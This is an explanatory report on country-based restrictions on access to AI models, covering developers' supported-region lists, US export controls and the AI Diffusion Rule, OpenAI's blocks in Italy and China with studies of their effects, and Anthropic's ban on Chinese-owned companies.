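# Country-based restrictions on AI developers' partnerships and model access

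## What it means to restrict AI by country

Country-based restrictions on artificial intelligence are rules that limit who may use an AI model, keep a copy of it or do business with its developer, based on a person's or firm's ties to a country. Many are company policy. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google (the maker of Gemini) each publish a supported-country list of places where people may use their models, and none of the three lists includes mainland China or Russia. Governments impose others. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

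The rules mostly affect frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House warned that such models in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. Developers share some of these concerns and also worry that a foreign competitor will copy their models. But they know that many people in the excluded countries would pay for access.

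### What a developer can withhold

A developer can refuse to let someone use a model, refuse to license the model itself, or refuse a business partnership. The three arrangements differ greatly in how much control the developer keeps once it agrees to them.

A developer keeps the most control over a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. People use it over the internet through an app or an API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests). Each request goes to a machine that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can refuse it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let the company suspend anyone's access without notice. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover business use of the chatbot Grok, let the company monitor usage, block particular questions or answers without warning, and suspend a customer, immediately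 if the security risk is urgent. The withdrawal of June 2026 showed how quickly a developer can cut off access, though users keep the answers they have already saved.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, usually under a licence, while developers of closed-weight models keep them private. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot cut off access to that copy. The licence may forbid use in a given country, and the developer may sue over a violation, but it has to discover the violation first, and the copy keeps working in the meantime.

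Partnerships fall somewhere in between, depending on the contract. If a company builds Grok into a product and sells it, SpaceXSI has no contract with the buyers. The company is responsible for them, must hold them to terms at least as protective as SpaceXSI's own, and must cut off an offender when SpaceXSI reasonably asks. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* likewise bind both the customer and the customer's users to Anthropic's policy on supported regions. Enforcing country restrictions through these contracts therefore depends on each company applying them to its own customers. Serving a closed model from a data centre abroad also creates a physical problem, because it puts a copy of the weights on machines in another state's territory. Developers can easily refuse an investor at the outset but would find it hard to remove one later.

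### Four tests of who is foreign

Anyone who wants to keep a model from some or all foreigners must first decide what makes a person or company foreign. Companies and governments use four tests, which can give different results for the same person or company.

Location is the easiest to check. The developer looks at the internet address a connection appears to come from and refuses the connection if that address is in an excluded place, a practice known as geoblocking. The test depends only on where people are. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns customers from supported countries that they may have trouble logging in while they travel in an unsupported one.

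An ownership test restricts companies according to who controls them, wherever they are located. Anthropic adopted one in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* excludes organisations controlled from places such as China, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. The change targeted a known way around the location test. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore are used to avoid controls and acquire US technology.

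A person keeps their nationality wherever they go. For the June 2026 order, the Commerce Department used the definition of a foreign national in US export rules, which is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The definition also covers companies incorporated outside the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

The last test is what the user intends to do. US export rules restrict military-intelligence uses by users from a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. Purpose can also be grounds for an exemption. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote use of advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, exempts Chinese companies' commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, because they pose a smaller threat.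 This test is in principle the fairest of the four because it addresses the harm directly, but it relies on users to describe their own purposes, and those with harmful purposes have good reason to misrepresent them.

The table applies one real rule of each kind to four hypothetical cases. The engineer in Shanghai is a Chinese citizen with a Chinese employer, a parent company in Beijing owns all of the Singapore subsidiary, and the Chinese citizen in San Francisco works for an American firm on a visa and is not a permanent resident.

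| | Location: Anthropic's country list | Ownership: Anthropic's 50% rule | Nationality: US order of June 2026 | Intended use: US rule on military intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer in Shanghai | Out | Out, because of the employer | Out | Out only if the work serves military intelligence |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | In | Out | Out | Out only if the work serves military intelligence |
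| Chinese citizen employed in San Francisco | In | In | Out | Out only if the work serves military intelligence |
| French hospital | In | In | Out | In |

Unlike the other columns, the nationality column excludes everyone, including the hospital. A narrower rule that named only Chinese citizens would not exclude the hospital but would still exclude the employee in San Francisco, whom neither the country list nor the ownership rule covers. Excluding that employee may or may not be wise. Rozenshtein points out that a nationality rule on a model can bar some of the researchers who would fix its faults.

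Each test also requires different information. A developer can easily see a user's internet address, but it needs company records to check ownership, passports to check nationality, and some way of monitoring what people do to check purpose. In June 2026, Anthropic had users' internet addresses but not their passports, so an order against foreigners also cut off Americans' access.

### Who decides, and why

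Developers choose some restrictions themselves. No US statute required Anthropic's ownership rule, for example. The company argued that Chinese law can compel firms to share data or work with intelligence services, and that firms under such pressure might use Claude to build military tools or improve rival models.

Other restrictions are required by law. US sanctions, administered by the Treasury, forbid dealings with listed persons or whole territories. They can cover services as well as goods, and those on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. Export controls require a licence, and a regulator may also order a company to stop serving the regulator's country. SpaceXSI's business terms require the customer to promise that neither it nor anyone who owns 50% or more of it is on a sanctions or export-control list, or is in a territory under comprehensive US sanctions. China is under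 a US arms embargo but not comprehensive sanctions, so an unlisted start-up in Shanghai could truthfully make that promise. Only SpaceXSI's own choice of where to operate would keep it out. The acceptable-use policy that SpaceXSI published under its earlier name, xAI, forbids operating in regions where the company does not offer its service, according to ConductAtlas' *Service Unavailable in Excluded Regions*.

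A company may also stay out of a country out of caution, because it is unsure what the law there requires or has not yet checked. A country's absence from a company's list is therefore weak evidence of hostility. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries, but still no Canada* describes an early expansion of Claude, in 2023, to 95 countries that did not include Canada. Google's chatbot was also unavailable there at the time, though ChatGPT was available. Nobody considered Canada an adversary, and it is on Anthropic's list today.

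The motives for these restrictions overlap, and companies seldom separate them. Anthropic, for example, attributes its regional limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" together. Whether a restriction comes from company policy or from law matters to customers who want to regain access, because a company can reverse its own policy quickly, while a legal ban lasts until a government lifts it or grants a licence.

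By this account, American developers exclude China from their hosted models mostly by choice, at least as far as US law goes. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology.

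### Export controls in plain terms

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. The US president imposes them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian technology with military uses. It maintains a list of controlled items and a set of rules called the Export Administration Regulations.

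An *export* usually means sending or taking a controlled item out of the country. The regulations cover physical goods and also "technology", meaning information that someone needs to develop or use other controlled items.

A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. US law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the code hasn't left the country, but the law counts this as an export to China.

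A *licence* is permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. BIS may review applications case by case or start from a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Licence exceptions allow certain classes of transactions without an application.

BIS normally makes rules in public, but it can act faster by sending a company an *is-informed letter*. In the letter, BIS confidentially informs that one company that it now needs a licence for a given export, and the requirement takes effect immediately. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and public restrictions have often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The order of June 2026 was an is-informed letter,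 the first used to restrict access to an AI model. Lawyers dispute whether remote use of a model is an export at all.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious American attempt to classify countries for AI purposes was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, during its last week in office. The rule dealt mainly with advanced chips and put countries into three tiers.

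The United States and 18 allies were in the top tier and could buy chips without limit. Existing tight restrictions continued for the bottom tier, which consisted of China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country was in the middle tier, with a cap equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count toward the cap. A company in the middle tier that met strict security standards could apply for up to 320,000 chips over two years.

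Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) gives the full list of allies in the rule's top tier. The list included ten European Union members, among them France, Germany and Italy, but left out the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal. EU officials objected, as did chip and AI executives. The exception for allies also excluded any user whose parent company had its headquarters elsewhere, so a data centre in Paris owned by an Indian company would not have qualified. The rule thus combined an ownership test with a location test eight months before Anthropic did.

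It was also the first US rule to put model weights under export control. It covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and BIS would have reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial, apart from an exception for users in the allied countries. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, because requiring a licence for something weaker than what anyone can download protects very little. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a stronger open model. The rule would not have covered people who use a model through an API, because they never receive the weights.

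The US government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with its main requirements, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the requirements would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

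The press release did not repeal the Diffusion Rule, however. A year later, GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect and that only its enforcement had stopped. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it because the government has five years to pursue violations. In the meantime, Commerce had drafted a rule that would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The Diffusion Rule was not formally repealed until November 19, 2026, as part of the rule on remote use of chips.

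That rule brought back part of the old design. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another arms-embargoed country. They also need one for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, unless the chips are for a US-based company and the exporter files reports. These requirements apply to chips and do not change the rules on using hosted models.

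### What exclusion costs, and what admission risks

A developer that refuses customers from a country gives up the revenue they would bring. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Investors valued the company at $183 billion at the time, so it could bear the loss, but the sum was not trivial for one change in the terms of service. The refused customers still want a model, and if they buy one from a competitor, the competitor gets the income and the experience of serving them.

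Admitting a country brings the risks of misuse and distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Someone sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model gains some of the stronger model's abilities, even though the stronger model's weights never leave the developer's servers. Developers forbid this in their contracts. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit using Claude to train other AI models, and SpaceXSI's do the same for Grok's outputs unless an order form expressly allows it. Both bans apply to customers everywhere, so a country restriction adds protection only where the developer doubts that it could detect a breach or enforce the contract.

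Misuse and distillation harm different parties. If a foreign intelligence service uses a model to write malware, most of the damage falls on third parties, so a developer that considered only profit would restrict access too little. Distillation by a foreign laboratory harms the developer itself, which therefore has both commercial and national security reasons to restrict access. When a company cites both, it is hard for an outsider to tell which one motivated the restriction.

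Governments face a similar tradeoff. In a single document, the Biden White House said it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and capped how many American chips most of the world could buy. The Trump administration decided that the caps damaged goodwill too much.

### The lists as they stand

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google list only the places they serve. OpenAI states that its API is unsupported in any location not on its list. Most of the world appears on all three lists, including the whole European Union, India, Israel, Taiwan and the Gulf monarchies. Vietnam, Laos and Turkmenistan are also on all three, so authoritarian government alone does not keep a country off. The table compares OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and the regions that Google gives for its Gemini API, as they stood in late 2026.

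| Places | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria | No | No | No |
| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| Kosovo, Venezuela | No | No | Yes |

The lists also differ slightly in the territories they cover. OpenAI serves Ukraine "with certain exceptions", which its list does not specify. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* has the same countries as its API list but adds overseas territories such as Greenland and French Polynesia. Google's list also includes Antarctica and the uninhabited Heard Island. A "no" in Google's column is less restrictive than in the others, because Google invites people outside the listed regions to try the same models through Vertex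 AI, its cloud platform for businesses.

None of the three companies gives its reasons country by country. OpenAI serves thirteen countries that Anthropic does not. Most of them have had a war, a coup or US sanctions in recent years, which suggests that Anthropic is being legally cautious, but Anthropic does serve Iraq, Lebanon and Haiti. The three companies are subject to the same US law but disagree about fifteen countries, so the law cannot explain those differences.

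## OpenAI's blocks in Italy and China

OpenAI has used geoblocking both to respond to a regulator and to enforce its list of supported countries. In spring 2023 it blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. In July 2024 it started blocking API traffic from China and other places not on the list, where developers had been using its models anyway.

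### The Italian order

On March 20, 2023, a data breach at ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, restates the grounds for the order. The authority saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model. ChatGPT's answers about people were sometimes false, although the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI also had no filter to check users' ages, though it said the service was for people over 13.

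OpenAI responded to the order by refusing connections from Italy. The order did not require a block, but ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so blocking was the quickest way to comply. According to IRIS Merlin, a database of media law, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report how it was complying. The block stopped OpenAI from collecting more data from users in Italy, but it did not remove what the model had already learned about Italians, and people in other countries could still ask about them.

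OpenAI offered to cooperate within days, and its managers met the Garante by video on April 5. On April 11 the authority set nine conditions for lifting the order, which the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists. Seven of them had a deadline of April 30:

- OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, written also for people who had never used ChatGPT.
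- It had to show users in Italy a privacy notice when they signed up or first came back.
- People in Italy needed a way to object to OpenAI's use of data about them that it had obtained from others.
- They also needed a way to have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted.
- OpenAI could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It had to rely on their consent or on "legitimate interest", another legal ground in the GDPR.
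- If it chose legitimate interest, it had to let users object to such training.
- It had to ask users in Italy for their age and turn away those who were too young.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. By May 15 OpenAI had to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. By May 31 it had to submit a plan for stronger age checks to exclude children under 13, and older minors who lacked a parent's consent.

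ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28. OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and added a form that let EU citizens keep their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. Italy's block therefore changed the service across the European Union. The order gave the regulator leverage because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and could meet most of the conditions in a few weeks by changing its own conduct. The Chinese developers whom OpenAI cut off in 2024 could not regain access by meeting similar conditions.

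### The fine and its annulment

The legal case continued for almost three more years. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it, had started training its models without first identifying a legal basis, had explained its practices poorly, had no system to verify ages, and had not carried out the campaign that the authority had required in 2023. OpenAI appealed to Rome's court of first instance, which suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it on March 18, 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

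The court decided the case on jurisdiction alone. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company established in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for data processing that affects people in several countries. OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, six days before the Italian order, but Ireland's regulator did not formally recognise it until February 15, 2024. By then the Garante had opened proceedings. It argued that it could still punish violations OpenAI had completed before that date, and it sent only the continuing ones to Ireland.

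The Tribunale di Roma disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. According to the opinion, if a company sets up in the EU while a case is pending, the case moves to the company's new lead regulator. The court held that this applies even to completed violations, as long as no regulator has made a final decision. It therefore did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

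The ruling struck down the fine but not the March 2023 order. No other EU regulator was the lead regulator for OpenAI when the Garante issued that order, and the court accepted that even the January 2024 proceedings had begun lawfully. If the Garante had the same concerns about ChatGPT today, it would normally have to work through Ireland's data protection regulator.

### What the Italian block did to programmers

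OpenAI's block in Italy was sudden, and neighbouring countries kept access, so economists could treat it as a natural experiment. They used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which records the time of every change. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* while the block was still in place. A year later, they replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied all four weeks of the block in *Beyond Code*. Each paper measured how much Italian programmers' activity changed and subtracted the change in other European countries over the same days.

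| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the block studied | First five working days, excluding Good Friday and Easter Monday | First four working days | All four weeks |
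| Overall effect | Software releases down about 50% for two days, among programmers with a listed employer | No significant change in output, but fewer resolved issues | Output down 6.4% |
| Less experienced programmers | No significant drop among newer accounts | About 10% more likely to be active in the first two days | Output down 15.2% |

The 50% drop applies only to releases, which are finished versions of software that programmers publish for others to install. On an average day, 2.4% of the programmers with a listed employer published one, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points for two working days. The estimate is imprecise; judging by the paper's standard error, the true fall could have been anywhere from about 10% to about 90%. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for programmers who listed no employer.

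The two later papers disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers did more without ChatGPT, and that project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. They suggest that ChatGPT often produced faulty code in early 2023 and that beginners lost time because they could not spot the errors, though it may also have been a distraction. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners did less without ChatGPT, and infer that beginners depended on it the most. In their data, more experienced programmers' output did not change significantly.

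Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to capture ChatGPT's effect, because software projects move through cycles of design, coding and testing. Their own weekly estimates do not support this explanation for the disagreement. Compared with the week before the block, output was 7.9% lower in the first week, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. It was statistically indistinguishable from normal in the second and third weeks and 7.4% lower in the fourth, though that estimate is only weakly significant. The results may differ partly because the two teams define beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky include everyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, about half their sample, while Bonabi and colleagues include only the newest quarter of theirs. The block probably reduced Italian programmers' output modestly, but it is still unclear whether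 beginners' output fell the most or rose.

Bonabi and colleagues also found that programmers took up new programming languages 8.4% less often during the block, although this result too is only weakly significant. Reviews of other people's code and similar contributions did not fall while ChatGPT was unavailable, but they rose to 9.6% above their earlier level once it came back. This rise is hard to explain, since losing the tool had not reduced the activity. The researchers suggest that programmers had time to spare again and spent some of it helping others.

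These numbers cover only public projects, so they leave out most of the code that companies write for themselves. They also reflect the loss of only one tool, since programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that completes code as they type. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether people had switched to Copilot by comparing projects in languages it supported well with projects in other languages. The effects were similar in both groups, which suggests that few people had switched.

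Many Italians looked for a way around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a connection through a server elsewhere, so the user appears to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index than the level Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated from other EU countries. Over that week, about 9% more people in Italy used unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. Neither figure shows how many people reached ChatGPT. To rule out a distortion from VPNs, Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis for the first week alone, assuming that few people had started using one so early, but the search data make that assumption doubtful. If many people did get through, the studies understate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

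### Chinese users before the cut-off

OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong. Early users needed an internet address and a phone number from a supported country to open an account. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) describes the trade that quickly developed to get around these checks, in which people bought ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and suitable internet addresses, or used an intermediary's server. Chinese developers could also reach the models through the API, according to the South China Morning Post. Some start-ups built products on it, the state-run China Daily reported in *US firm's AI tech ban set to inspire homegrown innovation*.

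To estimate how many scientists in excluded countries used ChatGPT, Bao and colleagues had it polish abstracts written before its release, then trained software to tell the original and polished versions apart. The polished versions used words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more often. The researchers then ran the software on preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication. By August 2023 it flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, opened to the general public only on August 31, so Chinese alternatives can't explain much of the difference.

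In roughly the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major competitor, the researchers found no significant difference in use between countries with and without legal access. Over the longer period, after adjusting for subject, use in the excluded countries was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine and 2.2 points higher in fields such as computing, mathematics and physics. More than 80% of the preprints from excluded countries came from China, so the result is little evidence about the other countries.

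Chinese scientists have an unusually strong reason to use ChatGPT because they have to publish in English, so they might have used it even more without the block. Bao and colleagues tried to test this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. They again found no difference at first and higher use later in the countries excluded from ChatGPT. This comparison helps, but Chinese and South Korean scientists, for example, may differ in many ways besides access to ChatGPT, so it cannot show what Chinese use would have been without the block. The software also detects only a style of writing in abstracts, so it misses people who use ChatGPT for other work. Still, one in five Chinese preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, so the block clearly did not stop scientists from using it.

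Evidence from programming, by contrast, is consistent with an effective block. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) applied similar detection software to 80 million code changes on GitHub. It estimated that by December 2024 AI was writing 30.1% of new Python functions by US contributors, compared with 24.3% in Germany, 21.6% in India, 15.4% in Russia and 11.7% in China. The lower rates in Russia and China could also mean that programmers there had less interest in AI tools for other reasons, and the study was not designed to separate the two explanations.

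These studies are good evidence that geoblocking fails to stop determined individuals, but weak evidence about whether a developer can deny a frontier model to a foreign state or a large company. They followed individuals, mostly in 2023, who used a free or cheap chatbot for small jobs. A scientist who wants an abstract polished needs one account and a few minutes. A company that builds a product on a model needs a steady supply of API requests, which OpenAI can notice more easily. But a government or large company can also spend far more on evasion.

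### The cut-off of July 2024

On June 24, 2024, OpenAI emailed developers that it would take further measures from July 9 to block API traffic from places not on its supported-country list. The list then had 188 countries and regions, according to Shi (2024), in *US' OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China*. Mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau had never been on it, but OpenAI had previously tolerated or failed to stop much of the traffic from unsupported places. The developers who received the email had about two weeks to find another supplier.

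OpenAI gave almost no explanation. A spokeswoman said it was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from regions where it does not support access (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, considered whether OpenAI feared attacks that extract information about a model through its API, but found little evidence at the time that foreign adversaries were carrying them out. It suggested that OpenAI might instead have been anticipating new rules, because US lawmakers had begun to consider controls on foreign access to American cloud services.

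OpenAI expected its customers to screen their own users, but even willing developers could find this hard. The Decoder described one who received a warning email from OpenAI and then tried to block traffic from unsupported regions. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support staff said the offending requests came from China or Hong Kong. They made up about 5% of the developer's traffic and had apparently passed through a service run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The developer had several API keys, the codes that identify a customer's projects, and OpenAI did not provide enough information to tell which one the requests had used.

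Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer at the time, already offered OpenAI's models in Hong Kong through its cloud platform, Azure, and said customers there could keep using them. For developers on the mainland, it published a guide to moving from OpenAI's API to an equivalent service run by 21Vianet, its Chinese partner, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. A developer in Hong Kong who lost access to a model through OpenAI could therefore still buy it from Microsoft. Such gaps are possible when a restriction is one company's policy and the law does not require others to follow it.

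In late 2026, OpenAI's lists of supported locations for ChatGPT and the API still leave out mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau.

### The contest for OpenAI's customers

Chinese companies began competing for the affected developers. By the day after the email, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, a start-up backed by Tencent, had posted notices encouraging them to switch. Tencent and Baidu also made offers. Tom's Hardware (2024) reported discounts and "migration" plans, and said that Zhipu's plan included training, consulting and tokens, the units of text that API providers bill for. Other companies gave away free tokens.

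Critics objected that cutting off China handed OpenAI's customers to its competitors. Tom's Hardware expected the decision to speed up the development of Chinese models. *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024), from the state-run Global Times, predicts in its headline that the block will push domestic developers to catch up, but the developers and users interviewed for the article expected no significant impact on the industry. These claims are inconsistent, because a block that barely affected the market can't have pushed Chinese developers much.

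The main reply is that Chinese companies would have replaced American services anyway, because their own government kept foreign models out. Since 2023, China has required official approval to sell a generative AI model to its consumers. By March 2024, before OpenAI's email, companies had submitted more than 200 Chinese models and the authorities had approved 117, none of them foreign, according to DigiTimes. The market was also crowded before the email. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* notes that Alibaba alone had invested billions of dollars in at least five leading start-ups while developing its own model, Qwen.

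The timing does not fully settle the matter, because OpenAI had excluded China since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Chinese companies built their models without an official American competitor, and Beijing never had to decide whether to approve ChatGPT. But it had approved no foreign model by March 2024, so it would probably have kept ChatGPT from ordinary consumers. The argument that Beijing would have blocked OpenAI anyway is less convincing for business customers. Start-ups were building on OpenAI's API until July 2024, when OpenAI cut them off and Chinese developers gained a chance at customers they would otherwise have had to win from OpenAI.

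Adoption figures allow a rough test of the critics' argument, especially figures from outside China, where Beijing's approval rules do not apply. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap, open-weight models, had its strongest adoption in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. Euronews (2026) gives the report's estimates of DeepSeek's market share as 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Adoption was low in North America and Europe. Microsoft sells American models, so it is not a neutral observer, and 89% seems high for a market with so many Chinese competitors. But the pattern outside China fits the critics' argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exclude Belarus, Cuba and Russia, and many people there use a Chinese model instead.

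It is less clear what DeepSeek gained from this. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that few people in Belarus and Cuba use AI, so a large share there amounts to few users. It also reports that in many places DeepSeek's popularity coincided with its being the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. DeepSeek also did well in Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, which are on all three American companies' lists today, so exclusion cannot explain its success there. Phone defaults, promotion and price are more likely causes.

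Lack of access to American models is a good explanation for DeepSeek's share in Belarus or Cuba, but not for most of the success that Chinese developers have had abroad. In one week of June 2026, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers developers many companies' models, all came from Chinese companies (Fortune, 2026). Developers who picked a Chinese model there could generally have picked an American one instead. Fortune also reported that many developing countries see Chinese models as good value for money.

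## Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

OpenAI blocked requests based on their location, which did not stop a Chinese company's office in Singapore or London from using OpenAI's models. Anthropic's restrictions had the same gap until early September 2025, when the company stopped serving Chinese-controlled organisations anywhere in the world. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer focused on the AI industry, said no major US AI company had formally and publicly imposed such a ban before, as quoted in the newspaper Dawn's article *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*.

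### The wording of the rule

Anthropic does not serve organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it does not offer its products. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Anthropic's announcement names only China, but the rule also applies to Russia, Iran and every other place not on its list of supported locations. The Decoder reported that the rule took effect immediately.

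A year later Anthropic restated the rule. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8, announced revised conditions for using Claude from November 12. The *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use Claude, or give anyone else access to it, in violation of the company's Supported Regions Policy, a separate document that contains the ownership test. That policy excludes people in unsupported places. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), it also excludes any entity that is headquartered or incorporated in such a place, or that people or organisations there control or majority-own.

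Each criterion covers companies that another would miss. Alibaba and Tencent are headquartered in Hangzhou and Shenzhen but legally incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so a rule based only on incorporation in China would miss them. An American company's subsidiary in Shanghai is excluded because it is incorporated in China, even though its owner is American. The exclusion also covers the staff of such organisations wherever they are, as Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) and the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026) reported. An engineer from the Shanghai subsidiary therefore cannot use Claude for work on a trip to Singapore, although a rule based only on location would allow it.

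Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, and it mostly was. Corporate control had been part of the rule since September 2025, although Kommersant described that test as the key change. The explicit mention of people as owners does seem new. The numerical test of 2025 counted only shares held by companies, so a Singapore firm owned by one investor in Moscow was excluded only if it failed the general test. Under the 2026 wording, the investor's majority stake is enough to exclude the firm.

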